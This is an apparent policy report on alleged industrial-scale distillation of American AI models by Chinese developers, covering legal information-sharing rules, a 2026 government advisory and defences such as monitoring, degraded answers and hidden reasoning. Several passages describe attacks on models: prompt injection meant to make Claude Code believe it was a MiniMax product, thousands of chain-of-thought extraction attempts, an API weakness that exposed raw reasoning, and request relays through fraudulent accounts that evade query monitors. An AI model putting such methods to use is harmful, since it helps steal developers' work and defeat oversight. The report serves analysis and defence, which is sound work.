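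The government addressed a similar problem in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, stated that this law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that information about threats is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. That reasoning applies well to the network addresses of a known reseller of fraudulent accounts, but less well to a customer's daily usage, which is commercial information even when a company shares it for security.

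The Just Security article comes from the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation and other AI security risks. The institute wants Congress to then pass a safe harbor, a provision that makes specified kinds of cooperation lawful. Congress passed one for cybersecurity in 2015, a year after the agencies issued their cybersecurity statement.

Guidance alone may not be enough. A later administration could withdraw it, and a Justice Department statement about its enforcement plans would not prevent a customer or a competitor from suing. A safe harbor would last longer and give the companies a defense in court.

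There is still a case for issuing guidance rather than passing a statute. A handful of companies make the leading American models, and they could use a broad safe harbor to coordinate on matters unrelated to security. Guidance is also quicker to issue and easier to correct. It may be enough for exchanging technical warnings, which is probably already legal. Companies that want to agree on whom to block would need a statute more, but Congress would also have more reason to limit what the statute allowed.

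The House sanctions bill would create a voluntary, confidential channel for AI companies to report to the Commerce Department, but it would not protect them when they share information with each other. IAPS proposed that the government first investigate the legal barriers, including data privacy, and then recommend a remedy if one is needed. It also noted that the bill does not expressly allow reports to circulate within the government. A company's warning to Commerce might therefore never reach the NSA.

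### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

This law protects companies from certain lawsuits and from antitrust liability when they exchange "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's network address. It was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended it only until December 11, as part of a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

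The main obstacle to a longer renewal was in the Senate. Rand Paul, chair of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, insisted on adding a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to use the annual defense authorization bill to extend the liability protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

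On December 8, three days before the new expiry date, the law's future was still uncertain. On December 7, the Trump administration had told regulatory agencies to review their policies and encourage companies to share more information voluntarily, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). Regulators cannot extend the law's protections if Congress lets them lapse, though they can make reporting easier.

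Even a long renewal might not help much with distillation. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". A developer that trains a competing model on the answers, but uses its own name and pays full price, may have done little more than break its contract. The exclusion might not apply to a business contract, but the conduct would still have to threaten the security of a computer system or its information. A campaign that uses false identities to extract hidden reasoning fits the definition better. Congress could remove the doubt by listing AI security risks in the renewed Act, as Just Security suggests.

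### Passing customers' data to intelligence agencies

A company that gives the NSA records of a suspected distillation campaign may also be sharing conversations from people who had no part in it. These could include medical questions or an employer's source code, typed in by a reseller's ordinary customers. If Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, Anthropic's records also contain questions from people who thought they were using a Chinese chatbot.

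NSPM-11 protects privacy only in general terms. In section 2(d), Trump requires agencies to comply with the Constitution and with laws "safeguarding the privacy of American citizens" when they use AI. The section does not specify what a company may hand over, how long the NSA may keep it or whether the agency may search it for other purposes. Its wording also gives foreign customers little reassurance. EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to privacy and civil liberties in the memorandum. The confidentiality terms in the June 2 order are more detailed, but they cover developers' unreleased models, not customers' conversations.

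The 2015 Act has firmer safeguards. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act also has companies send their reports to the civilian Department of Homeland Security rather than directly to the NSA, although the department passes them on to other agencies, including the NSA. These safeguards depend on Congress keeping the law in force, and they may not cover distillation.

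Companies can reduce the risk themselves by sharing less. The lists in the four-company example contained cards, addresses and totals but no prompts. The companies could also replace each card number or address with a hash, a code computed from it. The same input always produces the same hash, so the companies could find matches without showing each other the originals.

Hashing alone protects network addresses poorly. The older, still common type has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so anyone with an ordinary computer could calculate the hash of every address and look up the original. Adding a secret key prevents this as long as only trusted parties hold the key. Even then, hashes and totals can show only that the same operator was active in several places. To establish that the operator was trying to obtain hidden reasoning, someone has to read at least some of the prompts.

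## The September 2026 accusations and their evidence

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of extracting "billions of tokens" in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They made the accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory, listed as AA26-251A in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water industry's security center. An advisory warns defenders and, unlike an indictment, does not commit the government to proving anything in court.

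The agencies' total of "billions" of tokens is very imprecise, since it could mean a few billion or several hundred billion. Anthropic alone counted about 190 million exchanges in its September report, which would come to 380 billion tokens if each exchange averaged 2,000.

### Six companies and their alleged targets

According to SecureWorld, the agencies say in their last entry that Z.AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop chain-of-thought reasoning. Anthropic separately says Z.AI used Claude's reasoning to train its GLM models.

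| Company | Period | American models | Capabilities sought | Chinese models said to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano", GPT-5; Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, agent tasks, writing, question answering | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image; "Nano Banana"; Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
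| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, creating images and characters | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4, Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Chain of thought, software engineering, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and 4.5; GPT-5 Pro and Mini, GPT-5.1 and its Codex version, GPT-5.2 | Coding, agent tasks | Step 4 |
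| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain of thought | GLM series (according to Anthropic) |

Claude appears in all six entries, GPT models in five, Gemini in three and Grok in two. Claude may appear most often because it is strong at coding and agent work, which are among the main targets. Anthropic may also have given the agencies more information than its competitors did. The Gemini entries go further than Google's February report, which accused no Chinese company.

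The entries also describe conduct other than distillation. The agencies say MiniMax employees used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve MiniMax's own software. That may have broken Anthropic's terms, but a programmer who uses the tool this way isn't necessarily training a model on its output. The agencies also accuse MiniMax of using prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the text a model reads, to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

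The broadest charge is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company that collects a lot of data may also have done a lot of other work. The roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 came to about 4.3 billion tokens, so billions of extracted tokens could supply all the data for fine-tuning. But DeepSeek had first trained R1's base model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens of general text. Distillation could therefore plausibly be the core of late training, but not of the whole process.

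### Routes to American models

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but the agencies describe several ways a developer there can get around the restriction. It can use an American company's API directly, through accounts that conceal its identity. It can also go through a cloud provider that offers the same models, or through an aggregator, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Cloud providers and aggregators have many legitimate customers, but they put another company between the developer and the model's owner.

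"Transfer stations" are gray-market resellers that pass requests to American models and hide who sent them. According to SecureWorld, they charge a fraction of the official price and get around both Chinese and American access controls. Anthropic says they open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and also use credentials stolen from legitimate customers. This would help explain the low prices, since someone else may be paying for the tokens.

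The agencies also accuse the developers of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. They accuse StepFun in particular of pooling employees' accounts and spreading work across them. A subscriber normally pays a fixed monthly fee, so heavy use can cost much less than it would through an API.

Some of this is less sinister than the agencies suggest. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) quotes a passage in which they highlight techniques missing from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, as evidence of "significant organizational investment". One of those techniques is choosing the cheapest route for each request. Any company with a large AI bill has reason to do that, so its absence from a catalog of attacks is unsurprising. Using false identities and stripping out information about the user are much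 better evidence of concealment.

A developer may be able to get training data without sending any requests to a model itself. Anthropic says resellers often save their customers' conversations with Claude without the customers' knowledge and sell them. It accuses SenseTime, which is not one of the six companies the agencies named, of buying such transcripts for training. It also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training. MiniMax could also have wanted the resale income, but that would not explain as well why the reseller doesn't offer MiniMax's own models.

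Purchased transcripts make it harder to infer from access to Claude who trained on its answers. A developer may train on the answers without any of its accounts appearing in Anthropic's logs, and the person who asked the questions may not have known that anyone would use the answers to train a model.

The same is true when a developer passes its own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day. DeepSeek allegedly selected customers who were using certain coding tools and relayed their requests too.

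### Hidden reasoning and the 24-hour switch

The agencies list extracting chains of thought among the more advanced tactics and cite the same kind of DeepSeek prompts that Anthropic described in February. In its September report, Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly exploited a weakness in how Claude's API handled earlier reasoning, which gave them the original text instead of the summary customers normally see.

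One unnamed developer first ran a trial of more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Claude's defenses stopped most of them, and the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is strong evidence of intent, because a customer comparing the quality of models' answers would have little reason to test thousands of ways around a restriction.

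Published accounts disagree about which company redirected traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. SecureWorld names MiniMax, but Paganini names Moonshot. It was almost certainly MiniMax, because in February Anthropic had described MiniMax making the same switch. The speed suggests that MiniMax had software ready for the change. But legitimate businesses also switch quickly to new models, and many need to change only one setting to do so.

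### Do the dates fit?

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the twelve, but Anthropic did not release it until September 29, 2025. Two others, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in early August, which is "mid-2025" only in a loose sense.

DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025. It later released updates under both names, and the agencies do not say which versions they mean. The table shows the first version that could realistically have been trained on each American model's answers, allowing a few weeks for collection and training.

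| American model | Released | First DeepSeek version that could realistically have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | R1 update (May 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
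| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus (September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI sold no models under exactly those names. The agencies probably meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, although "GPT-4 Mini" could also be GPT-4o mini, released in 2024.

Later versions can therefore explain the list of models but not the end date. DeepSeek could have used Sonnet 4.5 for V3.2 only if it kept distilling into the autumn of 2025. The most likely explanation is careless editing. Elsewhere in the advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek has been distilling "since at least late 2024" and give no end date, so they may have attached a list covering a longer period to a sentence about a shorter one.

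The mismatch matters most for the original R1, which started the public dispute. The list gives little support to the claim that DeepSeek built that version by extracting an American model's reasoning. Of the twelve models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini" existed early enough to be used for R1, and none of them was a reasoning model that routinely wrote a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 was such a model and was available by late 2024, but it is not on the list. The agencies may have unpublished evidence about o1. They also dispute DeepSeek's published training cost, saying it omits distilled data, but they did not estimate what that data cost.

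The problem with Moonshot's list is double counting. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models on it, but only 16 are distinct. "Nano Banana" is a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, which is also on the list, and the agencies count Claude Sonnet 4.5 a second time for its extended reasoning mode.

One of the 16 is GPT-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI published in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Moonshot could have downloaded it and trained on its output without opening an account, evading a restriction or breaking the terms of OpenAI's API. Its inclusion is hard to reconcile with the charge that the companies extracted "restricted proprietary functionalities". The list also includes GPT-3 and an image generator. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and its output would have done very little to improve Moonshot's newer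 models. The image generator would have been just as little help with mathematics and software engineering, two of the skills the agencies say Moonshot wanted.

The agencies may have copied the names from a list of every model that Moonshot's software could call, including those it used for comparisons and minor tasks. This is a guess, but it would explain the duplicates and the obsolete models. Such a list would be good evidence that Moonshot had access to the models, but much weaker evidence that it trained on all of them.

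A smaller problem in MiniMax's entry is that the agencies accuse it of distilling Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, which came out in October 2025, about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. The agencies may have meant M2.1, released that December. StepFun's entry has no such problem, since all the models on its list came out between August and December 2025. The advisory's errors are unevenly spread and make the exact lists for DeepSeek and Moonshot unreliable, but they don't refute the general accusation against either company.

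### What the agencies could have known

The agencies published their conclusions without the underlying request logs or account records, so outsiders have to consider how the agencies could have reached each one. American companies' logs would rarely have been enough to match a particular American model with a particular Chinese one. The agencies either had information from the Chinese side, such as internal documents or intercepted messages, or inferred the match from the timing.

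One accusation does suggest that the agencies had inside information. They say the developers have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" for detecting when an American company has altered its model's answers as a defense. These checks would normally run on the developer's own computers, where no American AI company could see them. But Anthropic says some developers used Claude to help write their training software, so they may have revealed such details in their prompts.

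Several other details in the advisory probably come from Anthropic. The 24-hour switch and DeepSeek's prompts closely match Anthropic's February post. The agencies also cite "industry disclosures" of proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, in SecureWorld's paraphrase, and the same post described one such network. On these points, the advisory shows that the government found Anthropic credible but does not add independent observations.

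The agencies described the Chinese state's role cautiously, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of about 55% to 80%, so if the agencies followed that convention, they left considerable room for doubt. Awareness is also a much weaker charge than direction, because a government can know about a practice without ordering, funding or even approving it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out this caution, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. CyberScoop goes further than the agencies did, describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by Beijing.

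The title is equally restrained. In it, the agencies described the companies as "China-Based". A month later, the NSA used "Chinese Government-linked" in the title of an advisory about hackers, so it evidently has a stronger label available when it wants to allege a connection with the state.

Anthropic's account of the relayed requests gives another reason to doubt close state control. According to Anthropic, the requests Moonshot passed to Claude included surveillance-camera data from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military. It says DeepSeek also relayed work by engineers building a police case-management system. A government that supervised the campaigns in any detail is unlikely to have let such material reach an American company's servers. Officials could still have known that Chinese developers were distilling American models without knowing about the relays.

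### Moonshot and Claude Fable 5

The most prominent accusation predates the advisory. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in blind tests preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which is programming the parts of a website that users see.

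Six days later, on Wednesday, July 22, Michael Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) also dates the post to that Wednesday. CyberScoop's September article dates it to June, which must be a mistake because K3 was not yet out.

Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models that let it switch quickly between methods of access. He also accused it of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, which is a separate charge, since a company can break chip controls without distilling anything. Johnson noted at the time that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew Moonshot had distilled Fable. In September the agencies repeated the distillation charge and said Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable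 data to train K3, but did not say how much.

Moonshot had little time to distill Fable. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on Z.AI's GLM-5.2, reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable in mid-June, after the US government restricted it and a day before GLM-5.2 was released. Moonshot released K3 about a month later. It would have had to collect Fable's answers before the suspension or after Anthropic restored access, and still leave time to train on them. Pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes longer than a few weeks, so Fable could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. Developers normally distill at that point, so the accusation could still be true.

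Anthropic's September report is harder to reconcile with it. The company wrote that only one of its cases, Z.AI's campaign, involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. It said the "vast majority" of the requests relayed from Moonshot over ten days went to Opus. That wording allows for some use of Fable, but not obviously for a "significant" amount.

Both accounts could be true. Moonshot could have reached Fable through a reseller that Anthropic never linked to Moonshot, or bought transcripts from one. Anthropic also presented its cases as notable examples, so it may have left others out.

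Some use of Fable would also be innocent. Moonshot says on its website that K3 "still trails" Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance, and describes results from its own set of tests. If Moonshot ran those tests on Fable, it sent Fable many difficult questions shortly before K3 came out. In a log, this could look much like distillation, although distillation should involve far more questions.

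The charge that Moonshot extracted Claude's answers on a large scale is considerably better supported than the charge that it used Fable to build K3. Anthropic published a count for the first, and OpenAI made a similar accusation about its own models three weeks after the advisory. The only public support for the second is the assertions of Kratsios and the three agencies.

### Replies and outside checks

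The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, though a spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed it. Moonshot had not replied to Johnson in July either. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because a company that may face American sanctions has good reason to avoid public statements.

The closest thing to a substantive answer is an earlier statement in DeepSeek's R1 paper that the company did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final stage of training R1's base model. The statement covers only OpenAI and one stage of training. It does not address the later versions of R1 and V3, the only ones that could have used most of the models on the agencies' list.

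Congress may be able to obtain more of the evidence. In April, two House committees opened a joint investigation of Chinese AI models that covers distillation. The committees can demand records from American companies but have much less power over companies in China.

Researchers can also examine K3 directly, because Moonshot offers its parameters for download. They could ask K3 and Fable the same unusual questions and look for shared mistakes or habits of phrasing. They would need to run the downloaded model on their own hardware, because Moonshot's API might return Claude's answers if Moonshot was sending some customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges. A close match would not prove that Moonshot had extracted the answers itself, since K3 might have learned from Claude's writing on public websites.

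## How companies detect extraction and make outputs less useful

Distillers use the same API as everyone else, so most defenses against distillation also affect ordinary customers. The table covers the stages from the opening of an account to the examination of a finished student model, perhaps months later.

| Defense | What the company looks at | What it does | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
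| Identity checks | Names, payment details, network addresses, affiliations | Refuses an account or asks for proof | Delays and some wrongful refusals |
| Usage limits | Number and speed of requests | Slows or stops heavy use | Interruptions for busy customers |
| Monitoring | Patterns within and across accounts | Flags accounts for review or closure | Wrongful bans, less privacy |
| Altered answers | Suspicions raised by monitoring | Sends answers that teach a student less | Worse service without notice |
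| Hidden reasoning | Nothing, since it applies to everyone | Returns a summary of the chain of thought | Less ability to check the model's work |
| Watermarks | The suspected student's choice of words | Shows that someone trained it on marked text | Slight constraints on wording |

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in July 2026 that the distillation problem had a technological solution, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Tests published since then only partly support his claim.

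### Sign-up and usage limits

By February, Anthropic had tightened identity checks on the types of account that distillers abuse most. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* lists these as educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups. Companies often give such customers cheaper or easier access, which would explain why distillers use these accounts. But students and new firms tend to have the least paperwork, so stricter checks will delay or turn away some of the people these programs are meant to help. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described a general trade-off between preventing misuse of AI products and keeping them easy to access.

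Identity checks also have to stop people who open accounts professionally. When Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Stricter checks make each replacement more expensive but probably won't keep out a well-funded developer for long.

A usage limit stops a single account from collecting a large dataset, but it does little against thousands of accounts that each send only a few requests a day, as Moonshot's relay accounts allegedly did.

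The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that companies look at the pattern of use as well as the amount. It tells them to compare an account's usage with its subscription, and to watch for new accounts that reach their maximum immediately and for traffic on the scale of a large business. A personal plan in use around the clock might be shared by several people, or it might belong to a new subscriber who left a programming agent running overnight to meet a deadline.

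### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when distillers are rare. Suppose a company has a million accounts, and 1 in 10,000 is distilling. That makes 100 distillers and 999,900 honest customers. A detector that catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 95 distillers and 9,999 honest customers, so fewer than 1 flagged account in 100 is guilty. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for any number of accounts:

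$$P(\text{distiller}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094$$

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last 5% of distillers, which would add only five guilty accounts to the list.

| Detector | Distillers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
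| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Two checks in a row, each catching 95% and wrongly flagging 1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The last row assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. In practice, both may often wrongly flag the same customers, because someone running a large benchmark can look suspicious by several measures at once.

Anthropic already checks for jailbreaks in stages. Its *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, which is more accurate but uses more compute. The first can have a higher rate of false alarms because it refuses nothing by itself. The same arrangement would suit detecting distillation, perhaps with a human investigator as the last stage.

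If the company in the example closed every account its first detector flagged, it would lose about 105 honest customers for each distiller it removed. It would do better to ask flagged customers for more identification or look for links between their accounts. OpenAI has banned thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation this year, according to an automatically generated brief from the Chinese news site DoNews (2026). The brief gives no figure for mistaken bans, so the totals are of little use in judging how well OpenAI's detection works.

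### Patterns across accounts

A question about algebra is not suspicious, but 1,500 similar questions in an hour might be. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested whole batches of requests instead of judging each one. Their program converts every request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far a new batch differs from normal traffic:

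$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

*k* is the similarity between two requests, *x* is a request in the new batch, *y* is a normal request, and the bars mean averages. If normal requests have an average similarity of 0.3 to each other and to the new batch, and requests in the new batch have an average similarity of 0.5 to each other, the result is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.2. The result would be close to zero for a batch of ordinary traffic.

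In tests on 14 combinations of extraction and normal traffic, the method raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches and caught every batch that consisted entirely of extraction requests. It caught 94% of batches in which a tenth of the requests were extraction, and 59% when a twentieth were. An alarm applies to the whole batch, so someone must still find the accounts responsible.

The false-alarm rate was much higher on real traffic. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the same test on weekly records of conversations with a chatbot. The test was set to allow a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it gave false alarms in 11.6% of weeks. Real users' interests drift over time, and users also behave alike for innocent reasons. For instance, hundreds of students can ask about the same homework problems before a deadline.

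Khilar therefore built a monitor that looks for groups of accounts whose requests differ in subject from past traffic in the same way. In each test, 50 simulated distillers sent about as many requests as typical users. Over 17 weeks of traffic that Khilar had not used to design the monitor, it caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. In earlier tests, methods that examined accounts one at a time caught almost none. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved a student model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

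These results depend on distillers being unusually common. The 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of those Khilar monitored. When distillers made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. In the base-rate example, distillers make up 0.01%.

The monitor also reacts to coordinated changes of subject, whatever the reason. When Khilar simulated honest customers running a standard mathematics test from 3 or 10 accounts, an early version raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. Khilar adds that campaigns relaying real users' requests, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did, may be impossible to detect from the requests alone.

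Payment and network records can partly offset this weakness. When Khilar identified 30% of a campaign's accounts in advance, as such records might, the method found 96% to 100% of the whole group. The test assumed the company knew the campaign's size and had ideal alarm settings, so a real company should expect to find a smaller share. The result still suggests that a few confirmed accounts, perhaps from another company's warning, would help more than a better detector alone.

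### Worse answers without notice

Closing a suspected account alerts the distiller, who can then open another. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies instead "subtly alter responses" so that distillers benefit less from them. The summary of their advisory recommends this for "suspected" attempts, whereas *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes it as meant for high-confidence cases. The difference could affect thousands of honest customers, as the base-rate example shows.

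SecureWorld lists three kinds of alteration: shallower reasoning, alternative reasoning that is also correct, and changes in style. Suppose someone asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. A full answer counts 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, subtracts the 6 numbers counted twice, and gets 47. With shallower reasoning, the model might give 47 and mention only that some numbers are multiples of both. With alternative reasoning, it might count the 53 numbers divisible by neither and subtract 53 from 100. With a change in style, it might write the steps as a paragraph or put the result first.

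All of these answers are correct, and any of them would serve a customer who wanted only the number. A person or a student model trying to learn the method would learn less from the shallow version. Some evidence supports this effect on models. The student agent that Yang and colleagues trained did much worse without its teacher's inspection steps.

The case for alternative reasoning is weaker. Guha and colleagues found that student models improved when they trained on many different answers to the same question, so a company that varies its correct solutions might even help a distiller. Variation might still disrupt a developer that wants its model to reason in one consistent way, but the agencies would need to show that this disruption outweighs the benefit of more varied examples.

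The agencies want companies to keep the change secret because a distiller who knew about it could switch to another route. But they say companies should tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators. An evaluator who didn't know could publish a low score for a model that customers never use, or miss a dangerous ability that the weakened answers hide. To tell these researchers, a company must first recognize them, and Khilar's results suggest that their traffic can look just like distillation. Evaluators could register in advance, although that would favor established institutions over independent researchers with new accounts.

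SecureWorld objects that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers too. A customer can see a refusal and complain about it, but may mistake deliberately shallower reasoning for a weak model. A software firm comparing Claude with ChatGPT might send enough test questions to look suspicious, get weaker answers from one of them at full price, and buy the other.

Honest customers may also be less likely than distillers to notice that a company is secretly altering answers. The agencies themselves say that Chinese developers have systems for detecting altered answers, which few ordinary customers have. A company could limit the harm by altering answers only after an investigator has reviewed the account, and by stopping after a fixed period unless new evidence appears. It could also state in its terms that it sometimes alters answers, without identifying the accounts.

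### Hiding the chain of thought

A company can hide a model's reasoning from every customer without having to decide who is a distiller. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this, at least for many of their models, by returning a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original. Much of their recent work has gone into stopping people from extracting the original. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators of the campaign that the company linked to Moonshot manipulated their exchanges with the model until it reproduced the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. Ordinary data security would therefore not have stopped them.

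OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Classifiers now check for leaked reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools. DoNews adds that extraction from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attacking models. These are large improvements against the methods OpenAI tried, but distillers can develop others, and even a 0.2% success rate would produce 2,000 leaks in a million attempts if nobody stopped them.

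Anthropic measured actual campaigns instead of staged attempts. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same range for reasoning tokens, "10 to 100 times lower". Any campaign Anthropic failed to detect would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

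The difference between a 90% and a 99% reduction is also considerable. Anthropic attributed 1.6 million exchanges a day to Alibaba. If the same reduction applied to those exchanges, Alibaba would need 5 days to match the 800,000 examples in R1's fine-tuning data after a 90% cut, and 50 days after a 99% cut. The comparison is rough because not every exchange makes a useful example.

Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate use, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). At that rate, a company that handled 100 million legitimate requests a day could still block up to 100,000 of them. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic may charge customers for a blocked request even if they get no answer. Refunding them would be an easy improvement, though distillers could then test the safeguards more cheaply.

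Every customer also loses some ability to check the model's work. O'Shei objects that people pay for reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents, because the chain of thought often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A summary may leave out the step that would have prompted someone to stop the agent. Companies could show full reasoning to verified customers who run agents in sensitive settings, but those accounts would become more valuable to distillers.

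### Do summaries protect the model?

Hiding reasoning is useful only if a student model learns less without it. OpenAI tested this by training student models on coding and defensive security tasks, using either exact reasoning or high-level summaries, followed by a small amount of reinforcement learning. The students trained on exact reasoning did better, according to O'Shei.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that researchers usually test a defense too early, right after the student has learned from the teacher's answers, whereas a serious developer would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning. When they did so, students that had learned from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini performed about as well as students that had learned from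 full reasoning. They showed their results to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before publication, and the companies approved the release.

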